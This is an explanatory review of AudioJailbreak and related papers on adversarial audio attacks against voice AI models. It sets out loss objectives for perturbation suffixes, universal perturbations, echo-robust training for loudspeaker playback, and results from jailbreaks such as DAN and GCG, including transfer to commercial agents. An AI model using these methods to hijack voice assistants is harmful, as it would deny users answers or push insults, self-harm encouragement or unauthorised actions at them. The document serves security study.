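# AudioJailbreak: adversarial sounds that hijack voice AI models through a loudspeaker

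## Voice models and the two kinds of attacker

AudioJailbreak is an attack on AI models that take speech directly as input. The attacker computes a sound and delivers it to the model just after a person finishes speaking. The sound makes the model give the response the attacker wants instead of answering the person. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on ten openly available models and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio.

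Chen and colleagues posted the first version of *AudioJailbreak* on 20 May 2025 and a revision the next day, both with seven authors. *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* later accepted an expanded version with ten authors, which must date from September 2025 or later because it cites a preprint from that month. The similarly named benchmark AJailBench is separate work by a different team, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who presented it in *Audio Jailbreak*.

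The name AudioJailbreak comes from attacks on text chatbots. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Whether a jailbreak can work when delivered as sound depends a good deal on how the model processes it.

### How the models take in sound

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts speech or other sound and answers in text, speech or both. A cascaded model runs three separate programs in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribes the request, a text model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Running the programs in sequence makes the system slow. The text model also never receives the sound itself, so tone of voice and anything else a transcript can't hold are lost, and a misheard word carries through to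 the answer.

In an end-to-end model, the language model works on a representation of the sound itself, not a transcript. There are two common kinds. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use continuous representations, in which an audio encoder (often the one from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser) turns the recording into vectors of real numbers that the language model takes in alongside its text vectors. SpeechGPT uses discrete audio tokens. It cuts the recording into short pieces and replaces each with an entry from a fixed list, and those entries are in the model's vocabulary along with the ordinary word pieces.

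This difference matters to an attacker because the attack needs gradients. A gradient gives the direction and strength of the small change, for every point in the recording at once, that would bring the model's response closer to the one the attacker wants. In a continuous model, every step from the sound wave to the response is smooth enough that an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the gradient exactly, adjust the recording slightly, and repeat.

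Discrete tokens break the chain, and Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, set out why, using SpeechGPT as their example. For each stretch of sound the encoder produces a vector *x*, and the model then picks the token whose stored centre *c* lies nearest:

$$I(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2$$

A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest centre and the response the same, so the attacker can't use the gradient to improve the sound. A larger change switches the token to a different one. Kang and colleagues worked around this by first searching for a sequence of tokens that produces the desired response, then shaping a sound wave whose vectors land close to those tokens' centres. More recently, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hard choice of token with a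 sampling step that has a usable gradient.

Chen and colleagues instead compute AudioJailbreak's sounds only on continuous models, then play them to discrete ones in the hope that they also work there. By their count most end-to-end models are continuous, so this restriction limits them less than it might. But it makes every AudioJailbreak result on SpeechGPT a transfer attack, even though SpeechGPT's parameters are public.

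### Reading text jailbreaks aloud

All this machinery would be unnecessary if an attacker could take a jailbreak that works in writing and have a speech synthesiser read it out. Chen and colleagues began by testing exactly that. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and combined them with five known text jailbreaks. Four of these are ordinary language that people wrote by hand:

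- DeepInception buries the request in nested layers of fiction.
- DAN ("Do Anything Now") tells the model to play a character without rules.
- In-Context Attack puts examples of answered harmful questions in front of the real one.
- Multilingual translates the request into other languages.

The fifth, GCG, uses gradients to compute a string of near-gibberish that is appended to the request. The four target models were the cascaded FunAudioLLM, the continuous Mini-Omni and Qwen2-Audio, and the discrete SpeechGPT. All four also accept typed text, which allows a direct comparison between text and audio. Each prompt was tried ten times and counted as a success if a separate classifier model judged that any attempt had worked.

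The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded. The two right-hand columns are averages over the five jailbreaks.

| Model | Type | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Jailbreaks, typed | Jailbreaks, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | continuous | 2 | 18 | 13.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | continuous | 2 | 4 | 61.6 | 15.8 |
| SpeechGPT | discrete | 40 | 16 | 53.2 | 7.8 |
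| FunAudioLLM | cascaded | 10 | 24 | 82.2 | 76.6 |

On the three end-to-end models, the jailbreaks had an average success rate of 42.7% when typed and 9.1% when spoken. On the cascaded model, the rate fell only from 82.2% to 76.6%, which makes sense because its language model works from text either way. Surprisingly, the plain harmful request read aloud without a jailbreak did slightly better than the spoken jailbreaks on the end-to-end models, averaging 12.7%.

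Individual attacks varied around these averages. DAN's success rate fell from 100% when typed to 0% when spoken on both Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, while DeepInception's spoken version still succeeded 58% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. GCG did better than the plain spoken request on all three end-to-end models, though by only one percentage point on Mini-Omni.

In the journal version, Chen and colleagues added measurements that attribute the drop mainly to length. As recordings, the four hand-written jailbreaks average between 41 and 136 seconds, but the Whisper encoder has a fixed limit of 30 seconds. For discrete models, the limit is on the number of tokens. The recordings average between 1,175 and 4,082 audio tokens, eight to ten times as many as the same words in text, and SpeechGPT's tokenizer has a limit of 512. In one example with In-Context Attack, Qwen2-Audio answered the question in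 the attacker's demonstration and ignored the one the attacker wanted answered.

GCG fails for another reason: parts of it cannot be spoken. About 7% of its computed text is punctuation, which a synthesiser doesn't pronounce. It also contains strings that aren't words. When the researchers transcribed the spoken version with Whisper, the word error rate against the original was 49%. This is why GCG's success rate fell from 49% to 15% on the cascaded model, where the other four jailbreaks remained effective.

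These attacks failed mostly because the end-to-end models did not receive the whole jailbreak, not because they recognised and refused it. A model with a longer input limit might well behave differently. The experiment also doesn't rule out spoken jailbreaks in general. Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests in response to feedback, converted each attempt to speech, and reached near-perfect success on OpenAI's GPT-4o speech interface in about 30 queries per request. The 9.1% therefore measures only how well existing text jailbreaks work when read, unaltered, to three open models from 2023 and 2024. It is a good reason to look for an attack that works on the sound directly, but it doesn't support broader conclusions.

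### The strong and the weak adversary

Chen and colleagues consider two attackers who differ in how much of the input they control.

The strong adversary controls all of the audio the model receives. In practice this is usually the user, who wants the model to explain something it would normally refuse to. The user records the request and adds a computed change, called a perturbation, to the recording. In the paper's notation, the model receives *x*⁰ + *δ*, where *x*⁰ is the carrier audio (here the spoken harmful request) and *δ* is the perturbation. Nobody else needs to be in the room, so it rarely matters what the result sounds like.

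The weak adversary can only add sound after somebody else's request, and doesn't know beforehand what that person will say or how long they will talk. The model receives *x*ᵘ ‖ (*x*⁰ + *δ*), which is the user's speech *x*ᵘ followed by the attacker's sound as a suffix. Suppose a woman at home asks a voice assistant for some comforting words after a bad day. As she finishes, a loudspeaker elsewhere in the room plays a short noise, and the assistant replies with an insult. The attacker therefore needs a sound that works after requests it was not computed for. Preferably, the sound also doesn't reveal the attack, since the woman is the victim and hears everything the assistant hears.

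The attack also has versions that don't use a loudspeaker. Some assistants retrieve outside material before they answer, and a hijacked server could attach the suffix then. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility of a humanoid robot that only its owner can wake. The owner would start the exchange, and the attacker's sound would redirect it. This scenario is speculative, since they did not test a robot.

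Independently of this distinction, attacks differ in what the attacker knows and how the sound reaches the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model's workings, including its architecture and parameters, but can't predict the random choices many models make when picking words, so the sound has to work across different choices. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the target and has to compute the sound on another model and hope it also works on the target. An attacker who uploads an audio file delivers exactly the sound they computed, whereas a loudspeaker adds room echoes and distortion from the equipment, which can easily ruin it.

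### Jailbreak or prompt injection?

Chen and colleagues use the word "jailbreak" for both adversaries' attacks. The term fits the strong adversary, but the weak adversary's attack looks much more like prompt injection, in which a third party slips instructions into the material a model is processing and so overrides what the user asked for.

Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from third-party injections by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, controls the whole input and aims to defeat the model's safety training. In a third-party injection, the attacker controls only some of the audio, can't see or change the user's instructions, and has to avoid the user's notice. The resulting response may do harm without breaking any safety rule, for example by withholding an answer or misusing a tool.

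By that standard, the weak adversary belongs on the injection side. Yet Chen, Wang and colleagues list AudioJailbreak among the attacks that need full access to the user's spoken instruction. That is true only of the strong adversary, and the May 2025 versions of AudioJailbreak already included the weak one. One difference between the two set-ups may have encouraged the mistake. The attacker studied by Chen, Wang and colleagues tampers with a recording that the user gives the model, such as a meeting to transcribe, while AudioJailbreak's weak adversary adds sound to the end of the user's spoken turn.

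In the main tests, the weak adversary tries to make the model open its response with a fixed, rude refusal to answer, which supports reading the attack as an injection. Safety training is hardly involved, since it teaches models to refuse. The harm is denial of service, because a person with an ordinary question can't get an answer. Success here also means something different from success for the strong adversary, which requires a classifier to find harmful content in the response.

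An appendix covers eight other kinds of response, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, incitement to violence and medical misinformation. Chen and colleagues tested these on a single model, Qwen-Audio, with a sped-up spoken command as the carrier. The success rate across all attempts ranged from 88.6% for encouragement of self-harm to 100% for "leakage of sensitive information". The latter label is overstated, because the target was only the opening of a sentence about a phone number, and an attempt could succeed without revealing anyone's data. The results do show that an attacker can choose among quite different sentences for this model to say, including some that would be dangerous for a vulnerable person to hear.

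### Earlier attacks

Several groups had attacked audio-language models before, and Chen and colleagues compare their method with these in particular:

- Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023) computed changes to images and sounds that plant an instruction in the model's own output, which then steers the rest of the conversation.
- VoiceJailbreak (2024) wraps a harmful request in a short story with a setting, a character and a plot, and has a synthesiser read it to GPT-4o.
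- SpeechGuard (2024) uses gradients to compute a perturbation that lies on top of the spoken request, which requires the attacker to have that request in advance.
- AdvWave, the two-stage method for discrete tokens, puts its computed sound after the harmful request and shapes it to resemble city noise such as car horns or barking dogs.

Chen and colleagues assign all of these to the strong adversary, so they present AudioJailbreak as the first attack of its kind in which the user is the victim. This seems right for the last three, but the work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues is harder to classify. There the user types an instruction, such as a question about a recording, and the attacker has tampered with the recording. Chen, Wang and colleagues count it as the one earlier third-party attack on models of this sort. Chen and colleagues reclassify it because they study spoken conversation, where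 users don't type anything, so an attacker who controls all the audio controls the entire request. That is consistent with their definitions, but it narrows their claim to AudioJailbreak being the first of these attacks to target a person who is *speaking* to the model, with a sound that comes after their words.

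## How the suffix is computed and which models it worked on

Chen and colleagues treat both attacks as minimisation problems. For the strong adversary, who controls the whole recording, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x^0+\delta),\, y\big)$$

*M* is the model, *x*⁰ the carrier audio, *δ* the perturbation and *y* the opening words the attacker wants in the reply, usually an agreeable phrase that restates the request. The loss 𝓛 is the cross-entropy, which falls towards zero as the probability the model gives *y* rises towards one. The attacker lowers the loss step by step using its gradient, while keeping every point of the wave *x*⁰ + *δ* within the range a sound file can hold.

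For the weak adversary, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x^u \,\Vert\, (x^0+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Here the attacker can change only what follows the user's speech *x*ᵘ.

### Why the opening words matter

Both objectives cover only the start of the response. The strong adversary also needs the model to fulfil the request after saying "Sure, here is", rather than refuse. The model often does, because it generates each token based on all the tokens before it, and text that begins by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it.

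Safety training does less to prevent this than one might expect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested text models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The same model without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, so a few opening words had most of the effect of safety training. As the researchers supplied more of the opening of a harmful response, the safety-trained models went from almost never completing it to completing it more than half the time.

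Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example responses don't start with harmful advice and then switch to a refusal, so the model is trained on almost no examples of recovering from a bad start. The evidence comes from text models, but end-to-end audio models are usually built on text models, so they probably have the same weakness.

Developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as a standard method, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if developers interrupt a response with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, they can detect a clear internal signal of whether the text so far is harmful. Either approach could weaken the strong adversary's attack, but both offer much less against the weak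 adversary's rude refusal, since that attacker wants only the opening words.

### Placing the sound after the request

The suffix is adapted from GCG, a text attack that appends a computed string to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens at each position, tries some of them and keeps the best. Chen and colleagues also append a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely, but on a continuous model they didn't need the trial-and-error search. Each point in a sound wave can change by a tiny amount, so they could follow the gradient directly.

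Earlier attacks on speech recognisers laid their sound over the person's speech and allowed for some misalignment. A suffix suits the weak adversary better because the attacker doesn't know how long the person will speak, and someone who hears a noise while talking may well stop and start again. The strong adversary has neither problem and could use either method. On Qwen-Audio, laying the sound over the request generally worked better than appending it.

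The attacker can't start the suffix at the exact moment the person stops speaking, so Chen and colleagues trained it to work without precise timing by inserting a silence of random length between the request and the suffix. The success rate stayed near 100% with an average delay of 25 milliseconds. It also reached 100% with a suffix as short as half a second.

AudioJailbreak argues that the victim is unlikely to notice the extra wait. It puts the total at 925 to 1,925 milliseconds, below the two seconds it assumes users will tolerate. But the parts it lists add up to as much as 2,025 milliseconds: the model's own delay of 400 to 1,500 milliseconds, a further 25 milliseconds, and the half-second suffix. The slowest case is therefore just over the limit, although few people would notice the difference.

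A more serious worry is that the assistant might start answering before the suffix arrives. Chen and colleagues reply that voice systems wait through a short silence before responding, and that systems which allow interruptions keep taking in sound while they speak. This is plausible, but the main tests don't settle it, because the model received the request and the suffix as a single recording.

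### Making one sound work for many requests

A sound computed for one request has no particular reason to work after another. Chen and colleagues' solution is to collect *K* ordinary requests, from public datasets or in the attacker's own voice, and minimise the average loss over all of them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x^u_i \,\Vert\, (x^0+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The requests *x*ᵘᵢ stand in for whatever the victim will say. Averaging over them is essential. When the researchers trained on a single request, success on unseen requests fell to nearly 0%. They also average over simulated rooms to prepare the sound for a loudspeaker.

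The strong adversary can also use a universal perturbation instead of computing a new one for each harmful request. The average is then taken over pairs of a spoken request and its own desired opening. This works only if the carrier audio contains the request. If the carrier is music, the perturbation itself has to convey the request, and a single perturbation can't convey fifty different requests.

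### How the tests count successes

The white-box tests cover eight continuous models: Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, LLaSM, LLaMA-Omni, SALMONN and BLSP. The transfer attacks target two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, and the commercial GPT-4o-Audio. The cascaded FunAudioLLM appears only in the opening experiment with text jailbreaks. The strong adversary makes 50 requests from AdvBench. The weak adversary's victims ask 50 everyday questions from a dataset for voice assistants.

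Because many models' responses are partly random, Chen and colleagues tried each prompt ten times and calculated two success rates. The per-trial rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the ten-try rate is the share of prompts that succeed at least once. If 30 of 50 prompts succeed exactly once each, the per-trial rate is 6% (30 of 500 attempts) and the ten-try rate is 60%. The ten-try rate is reasonable for a strong adversary, who can keep trying until a prompt works. The per-trial rate matters more for a weak adversary, since a victim is unlikely to tolerate ten interruptions.

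Both rates rightly exclude prompts that succeed without any attack, but for some models this seems to leave only a handful of prompts from which to calculate them. Qwen-Audio's ten-try rates include 87.5% and 37.5%, which fit seven and three prompts out of eight. One of SALMONN's is 66.7%, which fits two out of three. If those counts are right, these models complied with most of the harmful requests when someone simply read them aloud.

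Chen and colleagues also ran the strong adversary's attack on all 520 AdvBench requests. The base version's ten-try rate was 93.9% on Qwen-Audio and 90.6% on SALMONN. Rates for all the models were broadly similar to those from the smaller set, so the small samples probably didn't distort the overall results, though differences of a few points between models or methods mean little.

### White-box results

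The table gives success rates in per cent for the base version. Each pair shows the per-trial rate, then the ten-try rate. "Separate" means a new perturbation for every prompt, and "universal" means one perturbation for all prompts.

| Model | Weak, separate | Strong, separate | Strong, universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 100 / 100 | 82.5 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 100 |
| Mini-Omni | 100 / 100 | 40.3 / 70.0 | 35.3 / 75.0 |
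| Mini-Omni2 | 100 / 100 | 48.7 / 78.3 | 50.9 / 73.9 |
| SALMONN | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 100 / 100 | 83.6 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 100 / 100 | 53.6 / 53.6 | 37.1 / 37.1 |
| BLSP | 100 / 100 | 69.2 / 69.2 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| LLaSM | 88.0 / 88.0 | 85.8 / 97.7 | 44.0 / 69.2 |

With a separate perturbation, the weak adversary succeeded every time on seven models and between 86% and 89% of the time on LLaSM, whichever carrier audio the researchers used. The strong adversary's results varied much more. Chen and colleagues summarise them as "at least 46%", the lowest ten-try rate with any carrier, which occurred on LLaMA-Omni. The lowest per-trial rate was 40.3%, on Mini-Omni.

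AudioJailbreak gives two explanations for the gap between the attackers. Safety training teaches models to avoid the harmful responses that the strong adversary wants, so those responses are harder to force. It has also neglected the weak adversary, and on some models the spoken command worked without any perturbation. The paper also attributes the differences between models to safety training and describes the Llama model inside LLaMA-Omni as particularly strict.

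The scoring probably contributes too. The weak adversary succeeds if the response opens with *y*, which is what the computation optimises for. The strong adversary's computation also targets *y*, but to succeed, the model must go on to produce content that a classifier judges harmful, and the classifier is meant to reject responses that agree and then offer nothing. This second test would be harder to pass even with identical safety training. Carriers of music and sound effects, which contain no command, worked as well for the weak adversary as the base version, so the base version's audible command is not the main reason for that adversary's success.

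For the strong adversary, AudioJailbreak is only modestly more effective than the 2023 method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The two methods had similar success rates within ten tries in the same tests, and AudioJailbreak's advantage was mostly that it needed fewer attempts.

### How universal is "universal"?

In their introduction, Chen and colleagues report that universal attacks succeed at least 87% of the time for the strong adversary and at least 76% for the weak one. These figures are for one model, Qwen-Audio. The main results section gives a minimum of 73%.

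An appendix extends the strong adversary's test to all eight continuous models, with much weaker results. Ten-try success rates range from 30% on BLSP to 100% on Qwen-Audio and SALMONN, the two models with the fewest prompts counted. The average rate across the eight models falls from about 81% with separate perturbations to 66% with a universal one. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate falls from 90% to 42%.

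On Qwen-Audio, the success rate instead rises from 87.5% to 100%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a perturbation trained on one request can fit too closely to particular random choices of words, and that training on many requests prevents this. That may be so, but if only eight prompts count, the increase comes from just one more successful prompt.

The weak adversary needs universality more than the strong adversary, who can always compute a new perturbation for a new request. But the paper reports the weak adversary's universal results only on Qwen-Audio. The 100% results in the table come from sounds computed for the specific requests they followed, so they don't show how well the attack would work on requests the attacker didn't know in advance. The weak adversary's task is easier, so its universal attack might work better on other models than the strong adversary's, but these results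 don't establish that.

### Transfer to other models

The results so far are all for white-box attacks, which are much more reliable than transfer attacks. Even with ten tries per prompt, the strong adversary's transferred sounds succeeded on at most 4% of prompts against Qwen2-Audio and between 9% and 20.5% against SpeechGPT. Transfer worked better between some pairs of models. Sounds computed on LLaSM succeeded on 47.5% of prompts against Mini-Omni, 30.8% against BLSP and 22.2% against the discrete model ICHIGO. The success rate per attempt can be much lower, such as 15.8% for the LLaSM sounds on Mini-Omni.

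On GPT-4o-Audio, the strong adversary had no success. The weak adversary's base version succeeded on 13% to 34% of prompts in ten tries. In one example, the user asks how many stars are in our solar system. When the attacker's spoken command followed without a perturbation, the model ignored it and correctly answered one. With the perturbation added, the model gave the attacker's response. The perturbation can therefore make a difference even on a model whose parameters the attacker has never seen.

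The contrast between 0% and 13–34% fits the safety-training explanation, because a commercial developer works hard to prevent harmful instructions and has less reason to train against unhelpful replies. But GPT-4o is an old model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence that today's voice assistants are either vulnerable or safe.

### AudioHijack and discrete models

In April 2026, Chen, Wang and colleagues presented AudioHijack, an attack that uses tampered recordings and removes the restriction to continuous models. The user can type or speak the instruction.

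As with AdvWave, the step that replaces each stretch of sound with the nearest token has no usable gradient. A common workaround, calculating the gradient as though this step did nothing, fails here because the vectors before and after the step have different numbers of dimensions. AudioHijack instead uses a single token when it calculates the model's response, as the real model does, but substitutes a weighted blend of all the tokens when it calculates the gradient. The weights depend on how close each token's centre is and on some random noise. A slight change to the sound shifts the blend slightly, which provides a gradient to follow. This gradient is only an estimate, because the real model never receives a blend.

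To cope with unknown instructions, AudioHijack also averages over many examples. It adds a second term to the loss that favours sounds that get more of the model's attention, meaning the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. On the model Voxtral-Mini, sounds trained on a single pair of instructions, one typed and one spoken, succeeded on 18% to 65% of unseen instructions, depending on the target behaviour. Training on many pairs raised this above 77%, and the attention term added another 1 to 14 points. Training on a single pair thus did considerably better here than single-example training did in AudioJailbreak, where the success rate was nearly 0%, though the models, targets and scoring all differ.

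The tests covered 13 models: nine continuous, three discrete and one that combines both designs. The attack tried to make them refuse requests, state falsehoods, pass on a phishing link and misuse software tools, among other behaviours. On instructions not used in training, average success ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the behaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves few ways to steer the response. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, the other two discrete models, have more than 16,300 each and were about as vulnerable as the continuous ones. The poor results on SpeechGPT are therefore weak evidence about discrete models in general.

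Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent sounds computed on openly available models to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. Against the two agents that closely match an open model, the attacks succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the behaviour, and could trigger actions the user had not authorised. The third agent shares its audio encoder with the open model but has a different and larger language model, and the attacks succeeded against it 14% to 65% of the time. The researchers used only sounds that had already succeeded on the open model, which favours the attack. Even so, these rates are much higher than most of AudioJailbreak's transfer results, probably because the open models were so similar to the targets. A company that publishes one version of a voice model and sells another may be giving attackers most of the access they need.

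## Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

A loudspeaker reproduces some pitches more strongly than others and distorts loud sounds a little. The walls, floor and furniture then absorb part of the sound and reflect the rest, so the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by many weaker copies. It also picks up background noise, such as fans and traffic, and adds some distortion.

Ordinary speech usually stays clear when played through a loudspeaker in a room, and speech models learn from recordings made in ordinary rooms. A perturbation is easier to disrupt because the attacker's computation adjusts thousands of points in the waveform together, typically 16,000 for each second of sound, to suit one exact input. Unless the attacker plans for the room's effects, the computation does not favour a sound that still works after a room has altered it.

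### What a room does to a sound

A room impulse response is a record of what arrives at the microphone when the loudspeaker plays a single click. It depends on the room's size and surfaces and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are. Any recording can be treated as a rapid series of clicks of different strengths, so the response to one click is enough to predict the echoes of any sound. Each point in the recording produces its own scaled copy of the response, and the copies add up. This operation is called convolution:

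$$(x \otimes r)[n] = \sum_k x[k]\, r[n-k]$$

For example, suppose the signal [1, 0.5] plays in a room with the response [1, 0, 0.3]. The direct sound arrives at full strength, and one echo follows two steps later at 30%. The signal's first value contributes [1, 0, 0.3, 0] and its second contributes [0, 0.5, 0, 0.15]. The microphone receives their sum, [1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15], in which the last two values come only from the echo.

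In a longer recording, the echo overlaps sound that is still playing. It strengthens pitches whose peaks line up with the echo's peaks and weakens those whose peaks line up with its troughs. At 16,000 points per second, the room in this example would reduce a 4,000-hertz tone to 70% of its strength and raise a very low tone to nearly 130%. A real room has thousands of echoes, which produce a complex pattern of stronger and weaker pitches. Moving the microphone a few centimetres can change that pattern, and therefore the perturbation that the model receives.

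### Training on simulated rooms

Chen and colleagues deal with echo in the same way as unknown requests, by averaging over many examples. They collect *m* impulse responses from different rooms, pass the attack sound through each one and minimise the average loss. For the weak adversary, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x^u \,\Vert\, ((x^0+\delta)\otimes r_i)),\, y\big)$$

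where *rᵢ* is the response of room *i*. The strong adversary's version is the same without the user's speech *x*ᵘ. An attacker can measure a response by playing a click in a real room, or simulate one from the room's dimensions, its surfaces and the positions of the devices. The usual simulation treats each wall as a mirror and works out how far the sound travels from each reflected loudspeaker.

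The attacker doesn't need to have visited the victim's room. A perturbation that relies on one pitch arriving at a particular strength will work in some simulated rooms and fail in others, which keeps its average loss high. Lowering the average requires a sound that works in most of them. Such a sound will probably work in a new room too, if that room isn't very different from the simulated ones.

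The simulation uses convolution to reproduce echoes and absorption, but it omits background noise and the distortion of an overdriven loudspeaker. The weak adversary's formula also applies the room's effects only to the attacker's sound, although in reality the user's last words would still be echoing when the suffix began. Only a physical test can show whether these omissions matter.

### The test in a real room

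Chen and colleagues ran their test with background noise in one room, 10 metres long, 4 metres wide and 3.5 metres high. Consumer smart speakers played the sounds and a phone recorded them. The researchers then gave the recordings to the model.

On Qwen-Audio, the strong adversary's ten-try success rate was 88%. The weak adversary's was 100% with one arrangement of the loudspeakers and 70% with another. The 88% may again be based on only eight prompts, which would mean seven successes.

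The clearest result is that the weak adversary's success rate fell to 0% without echo training, even though Chen and colleagues had set no limit on the size of the perturbation. In earlier attacks on systems that identify speakers by voice, making the perturbation larger was often enough for it to still work when played in a room, but it wasn't enough here. The result also suggests that the successful attacks depend mostly on the perturbation, since the failed sounds contained the same spoken command.

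The May 2025 version compares these results with earlier attacks. The method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues roughly matched AudioJailbreak within ten tries when the researchers uploaded files, but it had no success through a loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues suspect that its careful tuning of step sizes produces perturbations that are especially sensitive to distortion. VoiceJailbreak, a story read aloud with no perturbation, did about as well through the air as when uploaded. It serves as a control, showing that the room damaged the perturbations but left the words largely intact. With echo training, AudioJailbreak did better than all three earlier methods in the comparison.

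Across the eight continuous models, ten-try rates fell from 94% to 100% at 1 metre to 30% to 70% at 3 metres. A drop is expected because the direct sound weakens as it travels, while echoes and background noise stay at roughly the same level throughout a room. They therefore make up more of what a distant microphone records. Three metres is an ordinary distance between two devices in a living room, so the lower figures are more relevant to the home attack that Chen and colleagues describe. Because they are ten-try rates, they also overstate how well a weak adversary would do.

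The paper doesn't state whether the sounds in these tests were universal. This matters because a weak adversary with a loudspeaker knows neither the request nor the room in advance. The published algorithm can average over both, but the loudspeaker results don't establish that doing so works. If the researchers computed each sound for the request it followed, the tests didn't cover unknown requests.

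The test has other limits:

- It used one room. Chen and colleagues also imagine attacks on information kiosks in public places and argue that noise would not prevent them. But much of their evidence concerns software that detects when a person has stopped talking, which is a separate matter from whether the suffix still works in a crowd.
- It covered only the base version, in which anyone nearby can hear the spoken command. The disguised versions might survive a room less well, or better.
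- The model again received finished recordings, so whether a live assistant would answer before the suffix arrived remains open.

The target was an open model running on the researchers' own computer. The loudspeakers and the phone were real devices, but they only carried the sound. AudioJailbreak's closing discussion nevertheless refers to "physical attacks against real-world devices".

### An earlier universal attack

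Three months before AudioJailbreak, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) reported universal audio jailbreaks in *I am bad* and played them through a loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues are therefore wrong to present AudioJailbreak as the first audio jailbreak with universal perturbations, and to state that researchers had tested earlier computed attacks only by uploading files.

The researchers attacked SALMONN, a model that accepts typed text alongside sound. They started with five short clips, including a piano song and a child asking about the highest mountain in the world. They computed changes to the clips that made the model likely to produce sentences from a collection of 66 insults. They left the typed prompt empty during this step, so the sounds couldn't depend on any particular request. They then paired each altered clip with typed harmful prompts that SALMONN normally refuses, and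 a second language model judged whether the responses were toxic.

The researchers also computed a one-second burst of noise to play before other recordings. When they trained it on four of the five clips and placed it before the fifth, it succeeded on 28.3% of prompts on average. A version trained on all five and played alone reached 40%. The burst is universal in that it can work with different typed requests and before different recordings.

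People heard many of the stronger sounds as noise, but a speech recogniser transcribed them as hostile first-person statements, which is where the paper's title comes from. Some quieter versions worked without any such statements appearing in the transcript.

Gupta and colleagues played nine of their sounds through a loudspeaker and recorded them with an iPhone 12 in a quiet room. The paper gives the distance as "4s", evidently a misprint. The average success rate fell by 17.2 percentage points, from 30.0% to 12.8%, the largest drop from any distortion they tried. Noise-removal software lowered the average by 9.4 points and silencing short stretches lowered it by 7.2, while filtering out very high and low pitches raised it by 1.5. The most successful sound had a perturbation too quiet for people to hear, and its success rate fell from 56.7% to 13.4%.

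Gupta and colleagues' sounds succeeded 12.8% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 8% they measured for random noise with no optimisation. Two of the nine sounds fell to 5%. Their conclusion that many of the sounds kept a considerable success rate is therefore generous. They had not trained any of the sounds to withstand echo, and the result agrees with the 0% that AudioJailbreak reports for sounds without that training, although the models and the definitions of success differ.

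Chen and colleagues don't list *I am bad* in their references, even in the later journal version. In the scenarios that Gupta and colleagues describe, the attacker is the user, and the harmful requests in their tests are typed. Their sounds also push the model towards toxic language in general, whereas AudioJailbreak aims for a chosen opening sentence. Chen and colleagues can therefore still claim priority for a universal suffix for another person's spoken request, and for echo training in this kind of attack, but not for the first universal audio jailbreak or the first loudspeaker test of a computed one.

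### What helps a sound survive playback

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland addressed the same problem with simpler random changes instead of simulating rooms. During training, they shifted the attack sound in time, added noise, and blanked out random bands of frequencies. The last technique, called SpecAugment, is standard in training speech recognisers.

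The researchers computed four-second noises meant to make Qwen2-Audio output a chosen phrase, such as "Hey Qwen" or a command to an assistant. They played each noise on an HP Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15, and fed the recording to the model. The table gives the share of ten responses that contained the phrase.

| Alterations during training | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
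| Time shifts | 0% |
| Time shifts and added noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and blanked frequencies | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

Blanking frequencies during training made the difference. A sound trained this way can't depend on any single band, so it can tolerate a room or loudspeaker that weakens some of them. Training with noise helped only once that problem was solved. This suggests that an attacker may need protection against uneven changes across frequencies more than a realistic model of echoes. But each setting had only ten responses, so the gap between 70% and 100% is just three responses.

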